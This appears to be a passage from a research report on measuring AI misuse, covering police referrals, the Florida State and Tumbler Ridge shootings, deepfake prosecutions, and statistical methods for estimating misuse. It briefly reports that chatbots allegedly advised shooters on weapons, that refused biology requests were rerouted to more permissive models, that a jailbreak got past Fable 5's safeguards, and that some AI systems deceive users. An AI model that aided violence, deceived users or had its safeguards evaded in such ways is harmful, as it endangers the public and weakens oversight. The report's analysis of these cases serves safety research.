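Requests for content almost doubled, and the other two types nearly tripled. More offenders may have used ChatGPT, but more detectives may also have thought to ask for chat logs. A warrant doesn't show that ChatGPT helped with a crime, because police may only want to know what a suspect was thinking on a certain day. The figures also leave out cases in which police found the conversations on a device and didn't need to ask OpenAI.

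In a referral, the developer contacts the police on its own initiative. An investigation can then begin before any crime has happened, and it depends on the developer's judgement of what a user might do.

If prosecutors bring charges, they must share evidence with the defence, and some of it may become public. Reporters obtained ChatGPT conversations from the Florida State University shooting case this way. A July 2025 filing listed more than 270 images and conversations from OpenAI as exhibits, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*.

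### Crimes that never reach a court

Criminal cases cover only a small part of misuse. Police don't solve every crime, and they may be unable to arrest an offender abroad even when they know who it is. For example, Anthropic believes the hackers it calls GTG-1002 work for the Chinese state, and if so, they are unlikely to face trial. Cases also take a long time, so convictions in 2026 may involve models that developers have since replaced.

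Prosecutors have no duty to mention AI either. A charge of murder or fraud is the same whether or not the defendant used a chatbot, and prosecutors with plenty of other evidence may leave the chat logs out. Most American defendants plead guilty, so no jury hears the evidence in their cases.

This makes AI-related crime hard to count from police records. Europol, the EU's police agency, describes how criminals use AI but does not appear to publish a count of cases. The FBI's figures cover complaints, most of which never lead to a trial. To produce a useful count, a police force would have to record AI use the same way in every case, including cases where it made no difference to the charge.

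### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded at least five others. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial had not begun as of May 2026, according to CrimeBytes (2026).

Ikner exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT in the year before the attack, according to AI Directory, and prosecutors consider just over 200 of them (about 1.5%) possible evidence. Prosecutors choose messages that help prove the defendant's intent, but a researcher studying how the chatbot affected him would need the full set.

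Some of the released messages are about loneliness. In others, Ikner asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, as WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reported. A few hours before the attack, he asked what had happened to other mass shooters.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT also advised Ikner on which gun to use, which ammunition it took and when the campus would be busy, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal.

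Whether the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT depends on what one assumes Ikner would have had instead. Without a chatbot, he could probably have found the same facts with a search engine, and as a student he likely knew when his campus was busy. The practical help alleged so far therefore looks small, but a year of conversation might also have affected his state of mind.

A victim's family member or friend could have called the police after reading the gunman's messages to ChatGPT. A federal lawsuit argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

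A murder trial doesn't have to settle either question, because Ikner's guilt doesn't depend on where he got his information. The civil suits are more likely to address them, since plaintiffs generally have to show that the company's conduct made a difference. A criminal case against OpenAI might also address them. Uthmeier is investigating whether ChatGPT aided the crime, and his office has demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, according to Fortune (2026). He has said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person, but no court has found that OpenAI broke the law.

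### Stabbings, fake images and malware

ChatGPT was also reportedly used in a school stabbing that injured three pupils in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. Atherton, who lists the case in the AI Incident Database, says only that the attacker reportedly used it in planning. A stabbing requires little technical knowledge, so the attacker could almost certainly have carried it out without a chatbot. The same is true of an attempted stabbing at a police station in Tira, Israel, two months earlier. A teenager had allegedly asked ChatGPT about ways to attack beforehand.

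AI matters much more in cases involving fake sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law from May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI or other software. Prosecutors have charged a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography, and a Texas man over fake pornography of women. If the allegations are true, AI made the images themselves. The New Jersey man could have edited photographs by hand, but hundreds of albums would have taken far longer.

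The number of prosecutions under the Act is a poor measure of deepfake abuse. The count includes cases involving genuine images, and it started from zero in 2025 because the offence was new. The incident database dates the New Jersey case to May 19, 2025, the day the Act became law, although people had been making abusive deepfakes for years.

A conviction is stronger evidence than a charge, but the crime may have done little harm. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used generative AI to write malware. He had no professional background in computing, so he probably couldn't have written it alone, though he might have bought ready-made malware instead. There were no reports of damage from it. The case is better evidence of uplift than the Florida shooting, even though the shooting did far more harm.

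In Egypt, a court reportedly convicted a man of blackmailing a relative with fake sexual content he had made with AI. People were blackmailing relatives with rumours and edited photographs long before they could use AI to do it.

Companies can also sue offenders directly. In 2026 Google sued a group it calls the Outsider Enterprise, accusing it of using Gemini to build phishing websites for text-message scams. Google is unusually well placed to know what the model contributed because it runs Gemini, but it also has an interest in appearing as the scammers' victim rather than their supplier. A civil suit requires less proof than a criminal trial, and if the defendants never appear, the court can rule for Google without anyone contesting its evidence.

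Scammers were building phishing sites long before Gemini existed, so the group could probably have run its scams without AI, perhaps more slowly or at greater cost.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the authorities. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. Around two dozen others were injured. Because she is dead, no criminal trial will test the evidence about her use of ChatGPT. The public has to rely on OpenAI, the police, journalists and the people suing the company for information about it.

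OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account. Staff then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

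The April 2026 lawsuits allege that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. This statement is from Edelson, the victims' law firm, and draws on news reports.

The two sides disagree about who made the decision. Thirty more lawsuits, filed on September 2, allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the RCMP and that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) also reports a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who said that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role in such cases. No court has decided which account is right.

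After the ban, Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name. A count of banned accounts would record this case as misuse that the company stopped in June 2025.

In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a media report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and had joined in violent fantasies. If this is true, ChatGPT may have given her practical help as well as a place to reveal her plans. Outsiders can't easily check the allegations because OpenAI has refused to give the provincial government the chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

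British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). For a call to have done so, the police would have had to identify the shooter, take the warning seriously and do something that still prevented an attack eight months later. OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the victims' lawsuits, arguing that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, where the police, school officials and mental health providers are (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but those witnesses probably know more than OpenAI about what a call would have achieved.

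The case also shows why the number of lawsuits is a bad measure of harm. Before September 2, according to Bond, people had filed just over 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms to chatbot users. The 30 new complaints, all about one attack, nearly doubled that total in a day.

### How a new threshold changes the count

OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals between the ban in June 2025 and the letter in February 2026. Its reviewers no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer Van Rootselaar's first account to the police if it discovered the account under the new rules. The same conversations could therefore add a referral to one year's count but not to the previous year's.

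The letter also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, kept "imminent and credible risk" as the standard for telling the police. This wording is close to the old rule's, so readers can't tell from it alone how much the practice has changed.

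Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 users in each quarter really are planning violence, and that the company loosens its threshold between the first quarter and the second:

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users planning violence | 20 | 20 |
| Users referred to the police | 50 | 200 |
| Referred users who were planning violence | 10 | 16 |
| Referred users who were not | 40 | 184 |
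| Planners the company did not refer | 10 | 4 |

Referrals quadruple although the number of dangerous users stays the same. A newspaper that saw only the second row might report a sharp rise in AI-assisted violence. The company might cite the same row as evidence that its safeguards had become four times as effective, when they had caught only 60% more planners.

OpenAI's real figures can't yet show which kind of change has happened. The company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It gave no figure for an earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has more than a billion users, so 200 referrals is about one for every five million people, and a slight change in how reviewers judge borderline cases could greatly alter the total.

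OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. One of its two examples is a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and, after his release in August, had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son.

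His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. If that is all it handed over, a court can't tell whether ChatGPT discouraged him, went along with the plan or suggested part of it. His arrest also doesn't prove that the referral saved a life, because nobody can know what he would have done if the police had not come. The referral may still have been right, since the police had to act on what they knew at the time.

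OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI loosened its criteria before that period, so readers won't be able to compare the results with those under the stricter rule unless the company adds older figures.

### The privacy argument

In the invented example, the looser threshold catches six more people who were planning violence and sends the police after 144 more who weren't. Many people would accept that trade to prevent a mass shooting. But people also use chatbots to write crime fiction, ask about the news or express anger they would never act on. Some will avoid talking about violent thoughts if they think the police may read the conversation, and that could include people a chatbot might have persuaded to get help.

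After the shooting, OpenAI raised the related concern that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived at their homes unannounced. The Brazilian case suggests that the harm can be much greater than distress, since the man lost almost two months of freedom before any trial.

Geist (2026) warned against "opening the police-reporting floodgates" by lowering standards in response to Tumbler Ridge. He would instead make companies disclose the standards they use and publish the total number of reports they make to police each year. If those standards proved too strict, the government could write uniform ones that balanced safety and privacy better.

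Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case showed the danger of letting companies regulate themselves rather than requiring them to report violent threats. He objected that the only people who examine the safety systems are those who profit from them. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

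Marple and Geist disagree about whether companies should have to report more threats, but both object to standards that a company sets in private. A legal duty to report would probably raise the number of referrals again, as a new duty did for child sex trafficking reports to NCMEC. To keep the figures comparable, OpenAI could apply its current criteria to a random sample of accounts it flagged under the old ones and publish how many it would now refer. So far it has disclosed the outcome under the current criteria for only one account.

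## Estimating rates and trends, and judging whether a rule worked

A company can change its referral total by rewriting its criteria, and most other counts of misuse can change for similar reasons. Researchers who study crime, medicines or road accidents also work with incomplete records, and some of their methods could make counts of AI misuse more informative.

### Dividing by the amount of use

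Misuse may rise only because people use AI more. To allow for this, analysts divide the number of cases by a denominator:

rate = recorded cases ÷ amount of use

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. In this invented example, recorded cases rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in a year.

| Denominator | Year one | Year two | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 120 million | Up 25% |
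| Conversations | 10 billion | 20 billion | Down 25% |
| Tokens (pieces of text) processed | 10 trillion | 100 trillion | Down 85% |

Cases per user show roughly how common offenders are, and cases per conversation show how much of the traffic is misuse. Cases per token are the least useful of the three rates. Tokens roughly track computing, and an AI agent can process a huge amount of text for one task, so the rate falls when programmers give agents longer jobs, even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

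In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tries to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic's disclosures, and lawsuits. Its usage index combines users, messages, tokens and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

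The fall was still large when the analysts removed any one series. But when they removed both the AIID entries and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' disclosures, the ratio rose sharply. They attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023.

The index is also a poor measure of misuse. The lawsuits it counts include copyright disputes, and the companies' figures mostly reflect enforcement. In 2024, a single bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative, and the analysts had to leave it out. The index stops in 2025, and Anthropic banned more than five times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. An updated index could therefore look much worse even if offenders' behavior had not changed.

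The company considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. It also wants insurers to cover AI agents, so it has an interest in finding that the technology is maturing. Even if the rate did fall by 80%, the number of incidents nearly quadrupled. The rate is the better guide to whether safeguards have improved, but the total matters more to a government that wants fewer victims.

Good denominators often come from reporting laws. California makes companies that test driverless cars report their collisions and the miles they drive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although the decline could easily be due to chance. They also compared the AIID's monthly count of driverless car incidents with the official collision reports. The correlation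 was 0.123, so one series accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Dividing such an unreliable count from news stories by an accurate number of miles would not produce a reliable rate.

Nobody keeps such records for deepfakes. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues counted the people who had bookmarked eight open-source deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. But many people bookmark software they never use, and the measure leaves out commercial "nudify" apps.

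### Reviewing a random sample

Prevalence is the share of all use that is misuse, and social media companies estimate it by reviewing random samples. Facebook reported in late 2020 that about 10 of every 10,000 content views were of hate speech. Because reviewers judged a sample of everything people saw, the figure included posts that nobody had reported or removed.

A chatbot developer could do the same with conversations:

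prevalence = violations found ÷ conversations reviewed

If reviewers found 10 violations in a random sample of 200,000 conversations, the estimated rate would be 5 per 100,000. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error alone, would be about 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000.

If the developer found five violations in a sample of the same size a year later, misuse would seem to have halved. But a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time if the true rate had not changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real halving, the developer would need to review roughly 900,000 conversations each year.

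People can't read that many, so a language model would have to do most of the work, and its mistakes could swamp the result. Suppose misuse really is 5 per 100,000, and the model catches 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. It would flag about 104 conversations per 100,000, some 20 times the true figure. Statisticians can correct for this if they know the error rates:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false-alarm rate)

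When misuse is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can cause a large error in the corrected estimate. If the rate were 0.11% but the developer believed it was 0.10%, the corrected estimate would be 16 per 100,000 instead of 5. It is safer for people to check every flagged conversation, plus a random sample of the others to find what the model missed.

In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, without seeing how an automated judge had labeled them. The researchers could then calculate how often the judge was wrong.

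Newer methods reduce the number of conversations people have to read. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combined labels from three cheap language models with a smaller number of human labels to estimate how many headlines in a collection were misinformation. The method needed 616 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with 742 for the best existing method. However, 55% of those headlines were misinformation, whereas a random sample of 616 chatbot conversations would probably contain no serious misuse.

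Reviewers must also apply the same standard every year, or grade some of the old sample again whenever the rules change.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample to estimate how many sexualized images a released AI system produced. After X let users edit posted pictures with its Grok model in one click, the campaign group sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total. Only 101 images in the sample were sexualized and appeared to show children. The group scaled this up to about 23,000, and chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

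The group counted anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualized and did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so the larger figure is not an estimate of abuse. But the group could have used the same method to test X's response. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9, 2026, and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14, but the sample ends on January 8. A second sample from late January, judged by the same definition, would have shown how much the content had changed.

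Outsiders could take this sample because Grok's images were public. Most chatbot conversations are private, so only the developer or an auditor with access can sample them. Sampling single conversations also misses schemes that offenders spread over many harmless-looking requests. Reviewers would have to sample accounts and read each one's history to find those schemes.

### Comparing independent lists

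Random sampling works poorly for influence operations and hacking groups because there are so few of them. Capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals, can estimate how many exist, including undetected ones, from the overlap between two lists of known cases.

Imagine that developers know of 60 operations, outside researchers know of 40, and 12 are on both lists. Developers know 12 of the outsiders' 40, or 30%. If they also know 30% of all operations, their 60 cases imply a total of 200:

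estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 operations, so the other 112 would be unknown to everyone. The 95% interval is wide, from about 120 to 265, because the lists overlap so little.

The formula works only if being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. Developers and outside researchers share tips, which violates this condition. If more sharing doubled the overlap to 24 without changing the length of either list, the estimate would fall to 100 and misuse would appear to have halved, although the true number was still 200.

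The estimate is too low if both groups mostly find careless offenders, because the overlap is then too large. It is too high if the groups specialize in different kinds of offender, or if investigators fail to realize that two cases are the same operation. For example, missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 267.

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate AI misuse, and existing incident databases are unsuitable for it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three databases that all rely mainly on English-language news. All three would probably miss an event that no reporter covered, and could easily all include one that reached a major newspaper. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments may suppress reports of terrorism-related incidents for national security, so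 some cases may be missing from every public list.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, planned to use capture-recapture but dropped it because some of the lists to be compared drew on the same records, so overlap between them would not have shown independent discovery. More complex formulas can allow for some links between lists, but not for a list that is partly a copy of another.

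Developers could make the method more reliable by recording how they found each case. Analysts could then set aside the cases that began with a shared tip.

### Weighting cases by severity

A count treats a fake dating profile and an attack on a hospital as equal. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, gives a whole malware campaign one record however many victims it had. To allow for such differences, analysts can give each type of case a weight:

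weighted total = sum of (number of cases × weight for that type)

The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose scams fall from 1,000 to 600 while serious break-ins rise from 10 to 20:

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 1,010 | 620 | Down 39% |
| A break-in counts as 20 scams | 1,200 | 1,000 | Down 17% |
| A break-in counts as 50 scams | 1,500 | 1,600 | Up 7% |

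Britain's Office for National Statistics weights crimes by the sentences that courts impose, so statisticians don't have to choose the weights. This wouldn't work well for AI misuse yet, because courts have sentenced so few offenders. The amount of money lost or the number of people injured would measure harm more directly, but developers often don't know either. Risk scores such as the one Guru and colleagues gave to hackers' accounts are a poor substitute, because a high score can reflect harm that never happened.

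The severity of incidents may be changing in a way that simple rates don't show. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst ones become more costly. Its evidence is a series of striking cases, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. These cases show that large losses are possible, but not how the typical loss has changed. Publishing the number of cases in each severity band would let readers decide how much weight to give each band.

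### Lessons from crime surveys and drug safety

National crime surveys, such as the American one described earlier, help criminologists estimate how much crime is missing from police records. If victims report 20% of frauds one year and 30% the next, police figures will rise by half even if the amount of fraud stays the same. Statisticians can correct for this change when a survey has measured the reporting rate in both years.

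A regular survey could track scams and fake sexual images. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the survey would be most useful for measuring the total harm and the share of cases that people report. Investigators would need other evidence to estimate how much of that harm involved AI. Surveys don't work for rare attacks, because even a sample of 100,000 people might not include a victim.

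Drug regulators face sudden surges in reports. In New Zealand, reports of side effects from a thyroid medicine rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months after the manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients and the press reported patients' complaints. Tests showed that the active ingredient had not changed. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but publicity clearly made people much more likely to report symptoms.

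Regulators therefore treat voluntary reports mainly as a signal that something needs investigation. One way they look for a signal is to compare proportions:

reporting ratio = share of reports about one drug that mention a side effect ÷ the same share for other drugs

If reports of every kind double for every drug, the ratio doesn't change. But it can rise when publicity links one drug to one side effect. Analysts can check for this by looking separately at reports from before the publicity. To find out how common the side effect is, they need medical records that show how many people took the drug, including those who never complained.

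AI developers could investigate surges in a similar way. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, people had more reason to report worrying conversations, and companies had more reason to refer them to the police. Reviewing a random sample of conversations from before and after the shooting under one standard would show whether users had become more violent or whether people and companies had become more alert to violent conversations.

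### Before and after a rule

To judge a rule, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it:

effect of the rule = misuse after the rule − misuse that would have occurred anyway

The simplest method assumes that, without the rule, misuse would have stayed at its earlier level. Abraham and colleagues applied this method to 22 events, including state laws, platform policies and the EU's AI Act. They adjusted the number of deepfake incidents in the AIID for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, then compared the three months before and after each event. Adjusted incidents fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 and rose significantly after Facebook launched a deepfake-detection competition in December 2019.

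Neither result is convincing, because the database contained so few incidents. It recorded an average of 0.2 deepfake incidents a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month over the next 15 months, so a typical three-month period had one incident or none. Since the unadjusted average rose slightly, the adjustments may have produced TikTok's apparent success. Abraham and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, but they also write that TikTok's policy worked, which the data can't establish.

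With a longer series, researchers could extend the trend from before the rule and compare it with what happened afterward. They would still have trouble separating the rule's effect from the effects of other changes. A stronger model released in the same month might make offenders more capable, and a popular new app might bring in millions of users.

The rule can also change how much misuse people find. Better monitoring can make a successful law look like a failure, as the example with the measurement equation showed. A law that punishes companies for every case they report could lead them to look less carefully, and the recorded total would then fall even if misuse didn't.

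A developer that changes its detection system around the time a law takes effect can keep the old system running alongside the new one for a while. Suppose the old system found 100 cases before the law and finds 80 afterwards, while the new system finds 160. The published total has risen by 60%, but the old system's counts suggest a 20% fall. Offenders may have learned to evade the old system, though, so the developer should also check a random sample of conversations that neither system flagged.

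### Comparison groups and displaced offenders

A comparison group can help separate the effect of a rule from changes that affect everyone. Researchers subtract the change in a group the rule doesn't cover from the change in the group it does cover. This assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the rule.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) applied a version of this method to AI misuse. The researchers studied what happened after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025, and the large deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down a week later. They collected weekly posts from 4chan and two other sites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending visitors there.

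For each deepfake section of a site, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a mix of the site's other pornographic sections, weighted to closely follow the deepfake section before the House vote. They used the gap that opened after the vote as their estimate of the effect. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for the other sections as if each had been the target of the law.

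| Section | Average weekly posts above or below the synthetic control | Share of tests with a result at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 3.7% |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 2.0% |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 53.5% |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 16.7% |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 10% |

The 4chan test had only ten sections, so the lowest possible result was 10%. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86% were requests for fake sexual images, often of classmates, coworkers or girlfriends.

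The study is good evidence that posting on these sites didn't collapse, but weak evidence that the Take It Down Act made things worse. Posts on Website A began to diverge from the control in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline for much of late April. Better image generators would also increase the number of deepfakes without affecting ordinary pornography, and with this method the difference would look like an effect of the Take It Down Act. The data end in September 2025, but websites had until May 2026 to set up the process for removing images that the Act requires, so the study could not test that part of the law.

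Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved between sites, but their figures also suggest that total activity grew. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. On Website A alone, weekly posts rose by more than five times that number. Unless MrDeepfakes was far busier at the end than on average, users moving from it can't account for the whole increase.

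Criminologists call such movement displacement. Studies of police crackdowns on small areas have often found that only some of the crime moves, and nearby streets sometimes become safer too. But switching to another AI model can be much easier than finding a new street corner. Displacement can also make a useless rule look effective, as this invented example shows:

| | Misuse before | Misuse after | Change |
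|---|---|---|---|
| Models the rule covers | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| Models it doesn't cover | 500 | 700 | +200 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

A researcher who used the uncovered models as a comparison group would credit the rule with preventing 400 cases (−200 − 200), although it had prevented none. If the uncovered models were open-weight, the extra 200 cases might not appear in any record, in which case even a simple total would show a false improvement.

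No study appears to have used a comparison group to test the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. A suitable group would be hard to find. Developers tend to use the same safeguards everywhere, so Texas is a poor comparison for California. Smaller developers fall outside SB 53, but they are also a poor comparison because offenders can move to their models. Researchers might instead compare types of misuse within one company. If a rule required stricter checks on biology but not on fraud, a fall in biological misuse alone would be some evidence that the rule worked, provided the company hadn't changed how it detected either type.

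Developers can run stronger tests of their own safeguards by assigning them at random. A company could require identity checks for a random half of its new accounts and review both halves the same way. Some people would open accounts until they got one without a check, so the company would have to link accounts that belong to the same person. Such a trial could show whether identity checks work on that service, but not whether a law requiring them everywhere would reduce total harm.

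### Data developers would have to release

Most of these methods need information that only developers have. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that deceive their users, concluded from public posts that such behaviour was almost certainly more common than it appeared, but that nobody could tell by how much without developers' internal monitoring data. The same is true of most misuse. To make the methods usable, each developer would have to release:

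- monthly users, conversations and tokens, for each product and country
- the number of cases flagged, reviewed and confirmed, by type of misuse, and the staff time spent on reviews
- the results of regular random samples, with the sample size, the reviewers' instructions and their error rates
- the dates of changes to models, rules and detection systems, with results from both the old and new systems for a period after each change
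- for each confirmed operation, when it began, how the company found it, and whether the harm was attempted or completed
- known victims and losses, with unknown values marked as unknown rather than zero

Developers could publish the monthly totals and sample results, which would reveal little about any user. Details of individual operations could expose victims or help offenders avoid detection, so developers could give those to an independent auditor instead. The auditor would match the operations across companies and publish only the size of each company's list and the overlap between them.

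## Whether pre-deployment tests predict the misuse seen later

Even complete records of misuse would come too late to guide the safeguards a developer chooses before release, so developers rely on pre-deployment tests. These tests are a good guide to the extent that their results match what people later do with the model.

### When an early measure can stand in for harm

Medical researchers often can't wait years to learn whether a drug saves lives, so they measure something that changes sooner. That measure can mislead them badly. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial, patients who took either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

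The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for such measures in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment changes the early measure must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome that matters. If the treatment is an AI safeguard and the outcome is harm, the early measure has to meet three conditions:

- It tracks harm, so that more of one goes with more of the other.
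- It responds to the safeguard.
- It captures the safeguard's whole effect on harm. For anyone who knows the measure, learning whether the safeguard was in place wouldn't improve a prediction of harm.

The heart drugs failed the third condition, because they also affected patients in ways that a count of irregular heartbeats didn't capture.

A count of misuse can also fall much more than the harm does. Suppose a service has 90 small-time scammers, who each steal $1,000, and ten gangs, who each steal $100,000. A new identity check stops 50 of the scammers and none of the gangs. Recorded cases fall by half, from 100 to 50, but losses fall by less than 5%, from $1.09 million to $1.04 million.

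Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify. Researchers need data on the early measure and the final outcome, with and without the treatment. They could collect this for fraud, which happens every day, but not for AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties. A measure that works for one treatment may fail for another, so a test that correctly predicts the effect of a filter may not predict that of an identity check.

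### Tests and misuse records against the three conditions

A test of what a model can do doesn't measure the effect of safeguards outside the model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model in two configurations. According to Anthropic's system card, the document that reports its test results, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A test of the underlying model's ability gives both the same score.

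Developers can also test a model with its safeguards switched on, but the result then depends on which attacks the testers try. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other techniques, including any that nobody has reported.

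Observed misuse reflects the effect of safeguards on the people they are meant to stop. But it can miss part of the effect on harm, because people who are blocked can switch to other models. According to Anthropic, after Claude refused to help with the chikungunya grant application, the developer of the platform behind the application rerouted sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and the research continued.

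So neither measure meets Prentice's standard, but either could still be a useful warning, because a measure can help predict harm without showing how much harm occurs.

### What the hacking tests showed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence separately for finding software flaws and for building exploits, which are code that takes advantage of those flaws.

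Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores that some sceptics had used to argue that the two models were equally capable came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and others came from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. These sceptics had also argued that the release of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe.

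The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In April, reports of serious flaws among 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262% above it. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

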